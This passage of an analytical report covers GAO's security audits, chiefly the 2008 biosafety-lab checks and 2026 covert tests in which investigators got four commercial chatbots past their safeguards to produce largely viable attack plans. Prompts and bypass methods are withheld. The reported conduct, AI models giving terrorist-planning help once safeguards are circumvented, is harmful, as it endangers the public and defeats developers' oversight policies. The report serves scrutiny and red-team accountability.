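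Lab C had changed the most. It had gone from three controls to six by having guards screen visitors, setting up a control centre and putting cameras on every outside entrance. It expected to reach eight by the autumn, after finishing its camera monitoring and linking the cameras to an alarm system. GAO gave it partial credit for two others. A guard stood at the main entrance day and night but was unarmed because officials considered armed guards too expensive. New gates closed off the loading dock, which the laboratory had let people use as a short cut into the building.

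Lab E went from four controls to six. It put heavy concrete planters along the road and was building a barricade to keep unauthorised vehicles out of a car park beside the laboratory. It also frosted the window, which did not count towards the total. A committee was considering further steps, and officials planned to apply for a grant for a better alarm system and more cameras.

The head of research operations at Lab E disputed the original score. He told GAO that the window was more than 7 feet 8 inches (2.3 metres) above the ground, with bulletproof glass, bars on the inside and an alarm, and that the designers had included it so that staff could tell day from night. GAO replied that the window had given a direct view into the laboratory from a nearby roof and was not blast-proof. Those were fair criticisms, but Lab E had the stronger argument, because the control on GAO's list concerned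 access and a barred, alarmed window that high up is a poor way in.

GAO had stronger answers on two other points. One armed supervisor, who normally responded to incidents, was no substitute for armed guards at the doors. The vehicle barrier the laboratory installed in 1999 with the FBI's approval had not surrounded the whole building, and the laboratory had since extended it. Even if GAO had accepted the window, Lab E would have scored five out of 15 in 2008.

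### What the CDC had not done

The two laboratories made these changes on their own. In May 2009 the CDC still had no detailed plan for carrying out GAO's recommendation. It listed three actions: a federal task force on laboratory safety, which dated from late 2007, before GAO made the recommendation; a series of workshops in December 2008; and a working group chaired by HHS and the Pentagon.

A private foundation had let GAO's investigators inspect its fences, but the working group, a committee of federal officials, refused GAO's request for its minutes.

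CDC inspectors also told GAO that their training and experience were mainly in safety, meaning preventing accidents and leaks. That may help explain why they had approved an open loading dock. The CDC was hiring a security officer, but it wanted recommendations from all the groups studying the subject before drafting a plan or asking for public comment on a new regulation. A sixth level 4 laboratory had opened too recently for GAO to include it.

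Kutz (2009), in *Biosafety Laboratories*, repeated these findings to the Senate homeland security committee on 22 September. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Security Improved at U.S. Biosafety Labs, GAO Reports* (2009), the committee's chairman and senior minority member had introduced a bill two weeks earlier to strengthen security and federal oversight at the laboratories, which they warned were still vulnerable.

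In October 2011 the CDC and the Department of Agriculture proposed a tiered system with minimum security standards for laboratories that hold the most dangerous organisms, including those at level 4. On its web page for *Biosafety Laboratories* (2008), GAO credits the proposal to its recommendation and marks the recommendation as implemented, although the CDC did not expect the regulations to be in place until October 2012. The agencies issued the final rule that month, four years after GAO published its table. The page does not list the new standards, so it does not show how many of the 15 controls became compulsory.

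## The 2026 covert tests of four AI platforms

In spring 2026 GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, and tried to get help with planning terrorist attacks. GAO could test the chatbots without telling the companies because its investigators needed only a customer's account, whereas the laboratories it checked in 2008 had to agree to let them in. All four chatbots eventually gave information that GAO judged useful to an attacker. GAO's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), is dated 16 October 2026, and GAO released it on 18 November.

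### The request and the design

The work began with a request from Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), she made it as the senior minority member of the Joint Economic Committee, a position whose requests GAO gives high priority. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported that she wanted to know how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that would worsen threats to national security and harm the economy. GAO had interviewed AI developers for earlier work, but it had not gone undercover as a customer.

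The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). GAO used survey and web traffic data to pick the four most widely used American platforms, which are not necessarily the ones a careful attacker would choose. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions GAO tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

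GAO wrote one scenario about an explosives attack meant to kill many people and another about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once.

GAO's requests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, but the investigators bypassed them and got usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. GAO warned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and the users in these tests were professional investigators.

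### How GAO checked the answers

A chatbot can produce a plan that reads well but would fail, so GAO checked the information through its own research, interviews with experts and surveillance. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said that a bomb squad commander had read one set of instructions and confirmed that the device would work. In a video interview that GAO published with the report, Walsh said other experts had confirmed that the attacks on the grid would have an effect.

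According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), GAO also found some inaccurate maps, some answers that overlooked physical barriers, and one proposed date that did not match any scheduled event. Walsh told Cybernews that the two platforms in the explosives scenario were "free of hallucinations", meaning invented facts. The wrong date probably came from one of those platforms, though, because a date matters mainly in an attack on a crowd. Walsh may have meant only the technical instructions.

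GAO judged the plans "largely viable" overall, though the report's title omits "largely". For safety, the auditors changed some of their checks and did not test every instruction. They assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed.

### What GAO published and what it kept back

GAO published the names of the four platforms, the two scenarios, the 12-hour limit and a table of the kinds of information each platform provided. It called them Platforms A to D in the table and the detailed findings. It withheld the prompts its investigators typed and their methods for getting past the safeguards, because these could help others repeat the tests. However, GAO's summary describes the techniques as common, so withholding the details mostly means an attacker would need more time to work them out.

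GAO seems to have decided for itself what the public could not read, whereas in most of the earlier cases an executive agency decided. Walsh told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about releasing the work at all, and compared keeping quiet to putting one's head in the sand. If GAO had issued only a restricted report, Hassan could still have used it to argue for a law, but the public would not have learned that products on people's phones had failed, and the companies would have had less reason to respond.

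GAO does not appear to have written a restricted version of the report. Its summary of the findings doesn't mention one, and neither do MeriTalk and FedScoop, which both described what GAO had left out. This is weaker evidence than a statement from GAO would be. If there is no fuller report, this case resembles the 2018 weapons audit, and the missing detail is in GAO's working papers. GAO would probably deny an outsider's request for the prompts under its disclosure rules.

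GAO released the report 33 days after its date. This is close to the 30-day hold that GAO allows a requester, and the thirtieth day was a Sunday. The release also came after the elections of 3 November, in which Hassan's party won control of both chambers. It is not public whether she asked for a hold.

GAO named all four platforms and reported that every one failed, so the letters used in place of their names conceal only which platform received which scenario and what it answered. In the 2008 report on five laboratories, GAO used letters to conceal which laboratories were weak, but they hid little because the group was so small. The group of platforms is even smaller, but matching a letter to a platform would reveal less.

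Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* described both platforms in the grid scenario as having later removed some of the information they had given. IBTimes UK reported that two companies had removed parts of the chat histories and that another had suspended an investigator's account. The suspension therefore probably came from a company in the explosives scenario. If that company acknowledged the suspension, each of the other three would have a one-in-three chance of having had the same scenario. Outsiders have few other clues, because they can't see a chatbot's records the way a reporter could see a laboratory's fence.

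### The companies' letters

GAO gave all four companies a chance to reply and printed their letters. It had not given the laboratories that chance in 2008. The table summarises the letters as IBTimes UK, MeriTalk, FedScoop and CBS News reported them. All four companies also wrote that they had improved their safeguards since the tests.

| Company and chatbot | Response to the finding | Objection or request |
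| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content | GAO had no comparison with what a user could do without AI; Anthropic could not verify the results |
| Google (Gemini) | Took GAO's work "very seriously" | GAO had tested earlier models |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Found three responses that fell short of its policies | GAO did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from its own |
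| SpaceXAI (Grok) | Described improvements to training and moderation | GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company considers lower-risk than free or foreign ones |

SpaceXAI's point is a poor defence, since someone planning an attack in the United States can buy a subscription, though a paid account may leave a payment record for the police.

### What the companies received in private

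GAO has long told the targets of its covert tests what it found. *Investigative Operations*, GAO testimony from 2007, describes a "corrective action briefing", at which investigators tell officials of the tested body that they were the subject of a covert operation, share the results and, if necessary, suggest remedies. A company that makes a chatbot also needs the results, because it can't easily repair a safeguard without knowing which requests got past it.

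By October, OpenAI had reviewed 325 responses from the tests, which it had evidently received or found in its own records, and had given the same requests to GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. Walsh also described a discussion with one company about more than 300 of GAO's prompts. He didn't name the company, but the number suggests it was OpenAI. The company's representatives told GAO that about a third of the answers were harmless, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something safer.

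Anthropic seems to have been less well informed. In October, months after the tests, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, thanked GAO's staff for their care with sensitive material and asked for "any additional detail GAO can share" so that the company could reproduce the results and perhaps use them to strengthen its safeguards. It is not clear whether GAO then sent more, or why OpenAI could review hundreds of responses while Anthropic could not verify GAO's findings.

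GAO had good reason to keep the prompts from the public, but that reason hardly applies to the company whose product answered them. Anthropic would have learned how to get dangerous answers out of its chatbot, which it needs to know to stop others from doing the same. If GAO worried that a company would block only those prompts and claim to have solved the problem, it could test again with different ones.

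### How much four tests can show

GAO conceded most of Anthropic's criticism of the sample, agreeing that the tests covered only one point in time, were too few for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between platforms. Since GAO tested each platform with only one scenario, any difference between two platforms' results might be due to the scenario, luck or the safeguards.

Even with this concession, GAO answered its question, which was whether someone could get this kind of help. One success was enough to show that for each platform. Four successes in four attempts also make it unlikely that such successes are rare, since investigators with an even chance on each platform would succeed on all four only about one time in 16. But the tests can't show how often an untrained person would succeed, so NHPR's summary of the report, that users can "easily bypass" the safeguards,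 goes beyond GAO's evidence.

By OpenAI's own count, its safeguards failed in three of 325 responses, or less than one per cent. Walsh accepted that the refusals and redirections almost showed off the company's safeguards, but said, "We got the nefarious information that we were after". Someone planning an attack can keep asking, so the share of requests a chatbot handles properly is a poor measure of protection against them.

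### The missing comparison with web search

GAO wrote that the details in the answers "were not novel" and that many were available on the internet. It was concerned that plans that could have taken weeks or months took hours with AI, and that the platforms could also raise ideas that basic research would not readily turn up.

Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured "uplift", or how much the tool adds to what a user could do without it. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of the work. That answer is weak because GAO made a claim about speed anyway, after timing the work with AI and only estimating the time without it. If a second group of investigators with ordinary search engines had needed two days, the finding would look much less alarming than if they had needed two months.

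Such a comparison can be made and published without endangering the public. RAND's *Red-Teaming the Risks of Using AI in Biological Attacks* describes an experiment in which several dozen researchers worked in small teams for seven weeks on plans for a biological attack, some with AI models and others with only the internet. Experts scored the plans and found no significant difference between the two groups. RAND published that result in 2024 without the details of any plan. The result is weak evidence about 2026, because the models were much older and the kind of attack was different.

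Even if a search engine could have turned up the same information, the companies' safeguards failed to prevent help that their policies forbid, which GAO also found.

### Older models and borrowed details

Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and the tests were about half a year old by the time the public read the report. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI put the old requests to GPT-6 Astra and found that it generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. FedScoop reported that the model refused the requests behind the three responses that had fallen short.

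OpenAI ran that check itself, using only requests that GAO's investigators had put to the old model, and GAO's report did not independently verify it. An investigator refused by the new model would have tried something else, as GAO's investigators did in the spring. In the CDC audit, GAO checked the agency's repairs before publishing, and it could have done something similar here. By GAO's own figures, a second round on all four platforms would have taken less than 48 hours of testing, though checking the answers would have taken longer. In NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026), Hassan replied to the companies that "the older models are still out there".

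OpenAI's complaint about who supplied which detail is harder to dismiss. MeriTalk reported that the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. GAO nevertheless wrote in its summary that each platform "took less than 12 hours to generate the attack plans", and Hassan spoke of a terrorist walking away with "a concrete playbook". If the investigators used their experience to fill gaps in the answers, someone without it might have ended up with a much less useful plan.

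GAO replied that its purpose was to examine how people could use commercial AI maliciously. It pointed to further information in its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. The reply addresses whether ChatGPT helped, but not how much. Readers would need to compare the prompts with the answers to judge that, and GAO has withheld the prompts. GAO could have reduced the problem without publishing either, for example by stating whether each part of a plan came from the platform, an outside source or an investigator. CBS News described the work as a performance audit, which would make it subject to the Yellow Book's rule that an omission should not lead readers to the wrong conclusion.

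### Why the tests say nothing about stolen models

Walsh said in the video that the results were evidence that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them". He was talking about what the chatbots would tell a customer. The tests do not show whether the companies can protect the models themselves.

Each chatbot runs on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The company's computers use the weights to work out an answer to a customer's question and send back only the answer. GAO's investigators did not try to reach the weights, or examine who inside a company could copy them, how the company guarded its data centres or whether it would notice a theft. A company could have a chatbot that never helps a terrorist and still keep its weights on a badly protected server, or the reverse.

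Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on his own machines, where no company can suspend his account or delete his chat history. Even a perfect score in GAO's tests would not protect anyone from him. To learn whether the weights are safe, GAO would have to examine the companies' internal security, which it cannot do through a customer account.

### What followed in Congress

GAO made no recommendations. It normally addresses them to federal agencies, and Walsh explained that this review covered third parties' products. GAO's public database therefore has no entry to show whether the four companies repair their safeguards, and any follow-up depends on Congress or another request. Scripps News reported that GAO would send copies to several congressional committees.

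Hassan is due to chair the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs from January 2027. On the day of release, she announced that one of the committee's first hearings would examine the risks AI poses to homeland security and critical infrastructure. She said that unless Congress acted, it was "a question of when, not if" someone would use AI to carry out a major attack.

In the NHPR interview on 24 November, she said she wanted to bar companies from releasing a new model until it was clear that its safeguards would prevent the kind of misuse GAO had found. She also wanted companies to report to the police anyone who tried to manipulate their models, and Congress to work out what defences the country's infrastructure needs, possibly including defensive AI. Democrats planned to combine the work of several committees into one package. She accepted that regulation should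 be done "intelligently" and in cooperation with the companies, but thought common rules would prevent a race to release models too early.

GAO's findings only partly support the first proposal. They show that safeguards on popular products failed, but such a test cannot prove that safeguards work. If investigators spent 12 hours on a new model and got nothing, a more skilled or patient user might still succeed. Anthropic told GAO that it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any single one can be defeated. A law requiring proof of prevention would therefore have to define how much testing counts as proof. A rule for new releases would also leave older models in use, a point Hassan made in reply to the companies. She has separately called for regular updates to safeguards, which could cover older models if required by law.

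At the start of December 2026, these were still plans. Hassan could not hold her hearing as chair until the new Congress met in January, and the president would also have to sign her package. She complained that the president would rather "go fast with AI" than regulate it.

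## Whether both parties trust GAO

Hassan, who requested the tests of AI platforms, is a Democrat, and any law she bases on them will need the signature of a Republican president whose budget office has called GAO partisan. No widely known survey measures trust in GAO by party, among either voters or members of Congress, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from who requests GAO's work, whether agencies act on it, how Congress helps choose GAO's head, and what politicians do when they dislike GAO's conclusions.

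### Who chooses the head and who asks for the work

A 1980 law gives both parties a role in choosing the Comptroller General. When the post is vacant, a commission of ten members of Congress recommends at least three candidates to the president, who nominates one for the Senate to confirm. Roll Call's *GAO chief’s pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025) lists the members: the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate (its longest-serving majority member), the majority and minority leaders of each chamber, and the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees that oversee GAO. A party that controls both chambers therefore has six of the ten seats. Congress can remove a Comptroller General only by impeachment or by a joint resolution for one of a few causes, such as neglect of duty.

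This process worked well for Gene Dodaro, who led GAO until December 2025. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn't be a White House 'lackey'* describes a year-long search that included interviews with 13 applicants, after which the Senate confirmed him in 2010 without objection. When Dodaro left, *Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Process to Select New GAO Head* (Morley, 2025) quoted praise of his integrity from James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, and Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on its Senate counterpart. The unanimous vote is much stronger evidence of trust than tributes to a retiring official.

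Members of both parties also ask GAO for work. GAO gives equal priority to requests from committee chairs and senior minority members, so a party keeps its access when it loses an election. Orice Williams Brown, GAO's acting head, told senators that requests and mandates take up at least 95 per cent of GAO's resources (Brown, 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). In the year to September 2026, GAO worked for 93 per cent of the full committees of Congress (GAO, 2026).

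Brown also described mandates, which account for about half of GAO's current work, as bipartisan by nature. That slightly overstates it, since a majority can write a mandate into a committee report over the minority's objections. But GAO addresses its report to the leaders of both parties on the committee, so neither side gets it first.

Republicans have also asked GAO to work on AI. On 18 February 2026 Brian Babin, chair of the House science committee, and Jay Obernolte, chair of its research subcommittee, requested a review of the federal and state laws that govern AI, including older laws that could apply to it (House Science Committee, 2026). They sent copies of the letter to two Democrats, Zoe Lofgren and Haley Stevens, and cited a bipartisan House task force that had called for such a study in 2024.

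The review could help one side of the political argument over state AI laws. MeriTalk reported that the request followed a December 2025 executive order aimed at overriding those laws, and that Obernolte was reportedly helping the administration draft a national framework. In 2025, 38 states adopted or enacted about 100 AI laws. If a neutral auditor found many overlapping rules, that would strengthen the case for replacing them with a federal law, whereas finding many gaps might help those who want more regulation. Babin and Obernolte presumably expected the first result, but they could not dictate the findings.

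On 17 March, August Pfluger, a Texas Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on counterterrorism and intelligence, made a request closer to Hassan's. He asked GAO how AI had changed what violent extremists can do and the work of the police and intelligence agencies that pursue them, and how those agencies cooperate with technology companies. GAO accepted the request but told MeriTalk that it was waiting for staff to finish other work. A Republican and a Democrat had asked GAO nearly the same question within a few months of each other.

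The same month, Comer requested a review of fraud in state-run federal programmes. When the first report arrived, he cited it in support of his committee's bills. The House Oversight Committee's press release, *GAO Report Affirms Oversight Committee Bills to Combat Fraud*, also criticised Tim Walz, the Democratic governor of Minnesota.

A member's request for a GAO audit is imperfect evidence of trust, because the member may only want findings to use against the other party. But those findings are useful only if the other party can't easily dismiss them, so even a cynical request depends on GAO's reputation. Members also keep requesting audits after GAO has published findings they disliked, which is further evidence of trust.

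### How many recommendations agencies carry out

By January 2026 federal agencies had implemented 77 per cent of the recommendations GAO had made five years earlier, according to Legis1, a website that covers Congress. The five-year delay gives agencies time to act, but it also means the figure covers recommendations made around 2020, before the disputes that began in 2025.

A different 77 per cent figure appears in GAO's annual work on duplicated and wasteful programmes. FedScoop's *GAO IDs up to $251 billion in cost savings across agencies* reported it as the share of recommendations implemented since 2011, but GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) shows that it includes partly addressed items. By March 2026, agencies and Congress had fully addressed 1,538 of 2,148 items, or about 72 per cent, and partly addressed another 124.

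GAO also makes proposals to Congress, which it calls matters for congressional consideration. It has made more than 1,150 since 2000 and counts nearly 80 per cent of them as closed (GAO 2026). Congress has probably acted on a smaller share, because GAO can also close a matter that later events have made irrelevant.

These rates are mainly evidence that officials find GAO's recommendations practical. An agency can fix its computers without trusting GAO, and its managers may disagree with both parties. The laws the parties pass are better evidence of their own views. Brown told senators that GAO's work had contributed to several provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, which Republicans passed without Democratic votes. One provision limits the taxes on health care providers that states use to fund their share of Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The Congressional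 Budget Office expected this limit to save $191 billion over a decade.

### The leaked Iraq draft of 2007

In May 2007 a Democratic Congress passed a law that funded the Iraq war and set 18 benchmarks for Iraq's government, covering its laws, security and spending. The law required GAO to report by the start of September on whether Iraq had met the benchmarks. President George W. Bush had sent more troops to Baghdad that year, and both parties expected the report to influence the debate over whether to keep them there.

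GAO sent a draft to the Pentagon and the State Department for comment. On 30 August the Washington Post published the draft's main findings. The newspaper's source said the draft came from a government official who feared that the administration would soften it before publication. GAO released the final report, *Securing, Stabilizing, and Rebuilding Iraq* (GAO-07-1195), on 4 September, so anyone could compare its ratings with those in the draft.

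| Rating | Draft | Final report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Met | 3 | 3 |
| Partially met | 2 | 4 |
| Not met | 13 | 11 |

Two security benchmarks moved from "not met" to "partially met". One called for Iraq to provide three trained and ready brigades for operations in Baghdad. Iraq had sent the troops, but some of the units were of limited use. The other called for the Baghdad security plan to leave no safe haven for outlaws of any sect or party. Iraqi and American forces were operating across much of the city, but temporary havens remained. In both cases, "partially met" fits the facts GAO published at least as well as "not met" does.

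The leaker was right that GAO would soften the draft after the agencies read it, but the changes were small. GAO raised two ratings by one step each, left the others unchanged, and still gave the report a subtitle stating that Iraq had not met most of its benchmarks. The State and Defense departments disputed some of the unchanged ratings, and GAO printed their objections without adopting them. It kept its rating of "not met" for reducing sectarian violence even though the Pentagon thought the draft had been too doubtful about the trend.

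The Pentagon's seniority, as well as its evidence, may have changed the two ratings. But the Pentagon had better information about Iraqi brigades than GAO did, and the comment stage is meant to correct factual errors. The leak also reveals little about the sensitivity review, which might remove a damaging passage without changing any rating.

Much of the political argument was about the test Congress had chosen. In July the White House had reported satisfactory progress on eight of the same benchmarks. The law required GAO to assess whether Iraq had met them, so a benchmark that Iraq was halfway to meeting could pass the White House's test and fail GAO's. GAO added a "partially met" category, which made its test less severe than a strict reading of the law. Supporters of the war could reasonably complain that Iraq had had too little time to meet the benchmarks, but that was a complaint about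 the law rather than GAO's audit.

### GAO's rulings on withheld money

The dispute that began in 2025 is about GAO's legal decisions. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974 to stop presidents from refusing to spend money it had approved. A president who wants to cancel spending must send Congress a special message and may hold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. GAO reviews these messages and decides whether the administration has broken the law. The Comptroller General can sue to have the money released, but Dodaro never did.

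In a "pocket rescission", the president sends the message so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up. GAO has considered this illegal since 2018, and it repeated that view when President Trump used the method to cancel nearly $5 billion in 2025. *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026), an article on the conservative website RedState, reported that he did it again in September 2026, with about $810 million, and that GAO again found a violation. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) apparently covers the same case. It was published on 29 September and reviews a message sent four days earlier.

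By December 2026, GAO had found that the administration's budget office had violated the act 12 times, according to a Federal News Network count cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026).

The officials who received these rulings attacked GAO itself. Russell Vought, director of the president's Office of Management and Budget, told a conference in September 2025 that GAO was "something that shouldn't exist". The Colorado Politics commentary *Senate and Trump on a collision course* (2025) reported that he had also told agency heads to treat GAO's reports and legal opinions as non-binding. Dodaro replied that Vought evidently did not value transparency and accountability.

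GAO has never been able to order an agency to do anything, so Vought's instruction was less radical than it sounds. His office argues that GAO has no authority over the executive because it belongs to the legislative branch. That is a serious argument about who may enforce the spending laws, but it does not show that GAO's reading of those laws is wrong.

He later made a different accusation, that GAO's legal assessments depend on whether a Democrat is in the White House. His best evidence is GAO's 2021 decision that President Biden's pause in border wall spending was a lawful delay while his administration changed its plans. Republicans had expected GAO to treat it as an impoundment. But GAO has also ruled against Democrats. In 2014 it found that the Obama administration had broken the law by moving five detainees out of Guantánamo without giving Congress the required notice, and in 2015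 it found that Obama's Environmental Protection Agency had spent money on illegal covert propaganda. Twelve findings against one administration are a lot, but that administration openly disputes the limits the 1974 act puts on it.

In spring 2025 the administration also tried to place a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk set up, inside GAO. GAO refused, writing that as a legislative branch agency it was "not subject to DOGE or Executive Orders". GAO's files hold unpublished findings about executive agencies, which a DOGE team might have been able to read.

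GAO went on to audit DOGE. *GAO Pans DOGE's Savings Claims, Ethics Practices* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported in August 2026 that GAO had found DOGE based its claim of $110 billion in savings from cancelled contracts, grants and leases on incorrect and opaque estimates.

### The fight over the budget

House Republicans sided with the administration and in June 2025 proposed cutting GAO's budget by nearly half for fiscal year 2026. A subcommittee approved the bill on a party-line vote of 6 to 4. Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025) reported that Democrats called the cut retribution for the impoundment findings. The House bill would also have required GAO to get Congress's approval before suing over impounded money. This supports the Democrats' reading, because a plan only to save money would not have needed that requirement.

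The full House committee passed the bill by 34 to 28. Two weeks later the Senate's committee, which Republicans also controlled, approved its own version by 26 to 1. Congress's research office, the Congressional Research Service, lists both votes in a report on legislative branch spending (2026). The Senate version left GAO's budget unchanged, according to Roll Call's *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts* (2025). The bill also paid for the Capitol Police and the Library of Congress, so the 26 to 1 vote overstates senators' enthusiasm for GAO. It still shows that Republican senators did not insist on a cut that their House colleagues wanted.

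The Senate's figure became law in November 2025. The same argument has since begun again.

| Fiscal year | House committee's bill | Senate's bill | Enacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | | | $811.9 million |
| 2026 | Cut of nearly half | $811.9 million | $811.9 million |
| 2027 | $611.9 million | $860 million (draft) | None by early December 2026 |

GAO asked for $860 million for 2027. Roll Call reported that the House committee again voted 34 to 28 on party lines, this time for a cut of 25 per cent, and again included a bar on impoundment suits. The Senate draft, from Susan Collins, the Republican chair of its spending committee, included neither. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, noted that temporary government funding would run out on 11 December.

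GAO's budget has been flat since 2024 while its costs have risen, so it has shrunk. Its staff fell from the equivalent of 3,556 full-time employees in fiscal year 2025 to a planned 3,353 in 2026, and would fall to 3,210 in 2027 even if Congress granted GAO's full request. FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* reported that almost 200 people had left after the first budget fight, and that the Information Technology Group had suffered particularly. GAO stores restricted findings about other agencies' networks, so losing the people who look after its own networks could put those findings at risk.

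Brown told the House that fewer staff might mean longer waits before new work starts. The wait on Pfluger's request is that kind of delay, though GAO did not blame it on the departures. GAO made 1,173 new recommendations in fiscal year 2026, down from 1,833 the year before, although it issued almost as many products. It has not explained the drop, which could be due to the mix of subjects as easily as to the loss of staff.

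### Security findings and legal rulings

Republican anger at GAO has concentrated on its legal work. Vought accused it of partisanship in its legal assessments, and the House's restriction concerned lawsuits. None of the Republicans who requested security or fraud work in 2026 seems to have treated the impoundment rulings as a reason to doubt the auditors. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, acknowledged "bipartisan agreement that the GAO does a good job and is objective" on the day his committee voted on a new head for the agency.

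GAO's impoundment rulings and security audits invite different reactions. An impoundment ruling concludes that a president's officials broke the law, and it limits what he can do with billions of dollars. A security audit finds that an agency left a default password in place or failed to catch a weapon at an entrance. Both parties dislike such lapses, and the agency can fix them without conceding an argument about presidential power.

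Members of both parties have requested GAO's security audits, and the objections have come mainly from the audited agencies and companies, which disputed GAO's methods. Agencies in the current administration have kept fixing problems the audits found, as the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs did in 2025 and 2026.

There are exceptions. Legis1 reported in August 2026 that NASA had made no progress in a year on four of GAO's priority recommendations, which included managing cybersecurity risks. Peters accused the budget office of refusing to cooperate with GAO's audits, and FedScoop described this as a common tactic across the administration. Jessica Lucas-Judy, a GAO director, told FedScoop earlier in the year that GAO still had "good relationships" with agencies and that they were still responsive. GAO has an interest in saying so because it needs those relationships,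 but it could hardly have checked the repairs at the State Department without some of them.

The distinction also offers limited protection. A 25 per cent cut would affect the auditors who test networks as well as the lawyers who rule on impoundments, and GAO's head is responsible for both.

### Who leads GAO now

Dodaro's term ended on 29 December 2025. GAO has had no Senate-confirmed deputy since the Nixon administration, so the law left him to name an acting successor from its staff. He chose Brown, then chief operating officer, who had worked at GAO for more than three decades. GAO's *Comptroller General* states that she has all the legal powers of the office until the Senate confirms someone. Long vacancies are normal. Charles Bowsher left in 1996, and his successor, David Walker, took office in 1998. After Walker resigned in 2008, Dodaro was acting head for more than two years.

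The commission did not meet in the ten months before the elections of November 2026. Paul then gave Democratic members less than 24 hours to submit names, according to a complaint by Democratic leaders that RedState quoted. The six Republican members sent three names to the White House. On 16 November Trump nominated one of the three, Eric Ueland, who is Vought's deputy for management at the budget office and a former Senate Republican staffer.

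Paul's committee held a hearing on Ueland's nomination three days later and approved it 8 to 7 on 1 December. Every Republican voted for him and every Democrat, including Hassan, voted against. FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* contrasts this with past bipartisan searches.

Whether the process was lawful depends on how one reads the 1980 law. Dodaro and Walker argued in Fortune that the commission had to draw up its list jointly. RedState countered that the law does not explicitly require the parties to agree, and since the majority party has six of the ten seats, the Republicans could probably have outvoted the Democrats at a meeting. James Lankford, a Republican who voted for Ueland, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was not sure it had followed the spirit. That seems fair, though his view of the letter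 is harder to defend if the commission never met.

Ueland told senators that he was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody". He supports GAO's existence, and promised to resist interference and to ask GAO's lawyers when he should step aside from a case. But he would not say whether his own office had broken the spending law. He said he had avoided reading GAO's findings so as not to prejudge them. That answer suits a nominee, but it is odd from the deputy head of the office those findings were about. As Comptroller General, he would decide whether to sue over the findings.

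Some of the strongest objections to Ueland's selection have come from Republicans. In comments to the New York Times quoted in The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury*, Lisa Murkowski accused her colleagues of choosing "to look the other way on our own law", and Collins found the link to Vought troubling. The New Republic's *Trump Is Sneaking One of His Cronies Into a Critical Post* quotes John Curtis of Utah, who told Politico that Ueland was well qualified but "the partisan pick for a very bipartisan office". Ueland later won Curtis over, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026).

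Heckman (2026) reported in *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* that Thom Tillis, who is retiring, has blocked Republican leaders from including Ueland in a package of nominees that the Senate would confirm in a single vote. So leaders would have to find time for a separate vote before Democrats take over in January.

Opponents outside Congress worry less about Ueland's competence than about how his appointment would affect trust in GAO's evidence. *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*, an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, reported that more than 20 former inspectors general had signed a letter against him. In a separate letter, 540 former GAO employees warned that if one party came to regard GAO's leaders as partisan, it could easily dismiss even the strongest findings. The signatories are obviously loyal to their old employer, but their point applies especially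 to restricted reports. Anyone can check a published audit against its evidence, but when GAO withholds the evidence, most readers can rely only on its reputation. The next Comptroller General will hold the post for 15 years.

If the Senate does not confirm Ueland in December, Brown will stay on as acting head. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has promised a bipartisan search once his party has the majority, according to *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (Heckman, 2026). Democrats would then hold six of the commission's ten seats, including one for Hassan as chair of the homeland security committee, but Trump would still make the nomination.

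## Whether Congress could have GAO review AI developers' security

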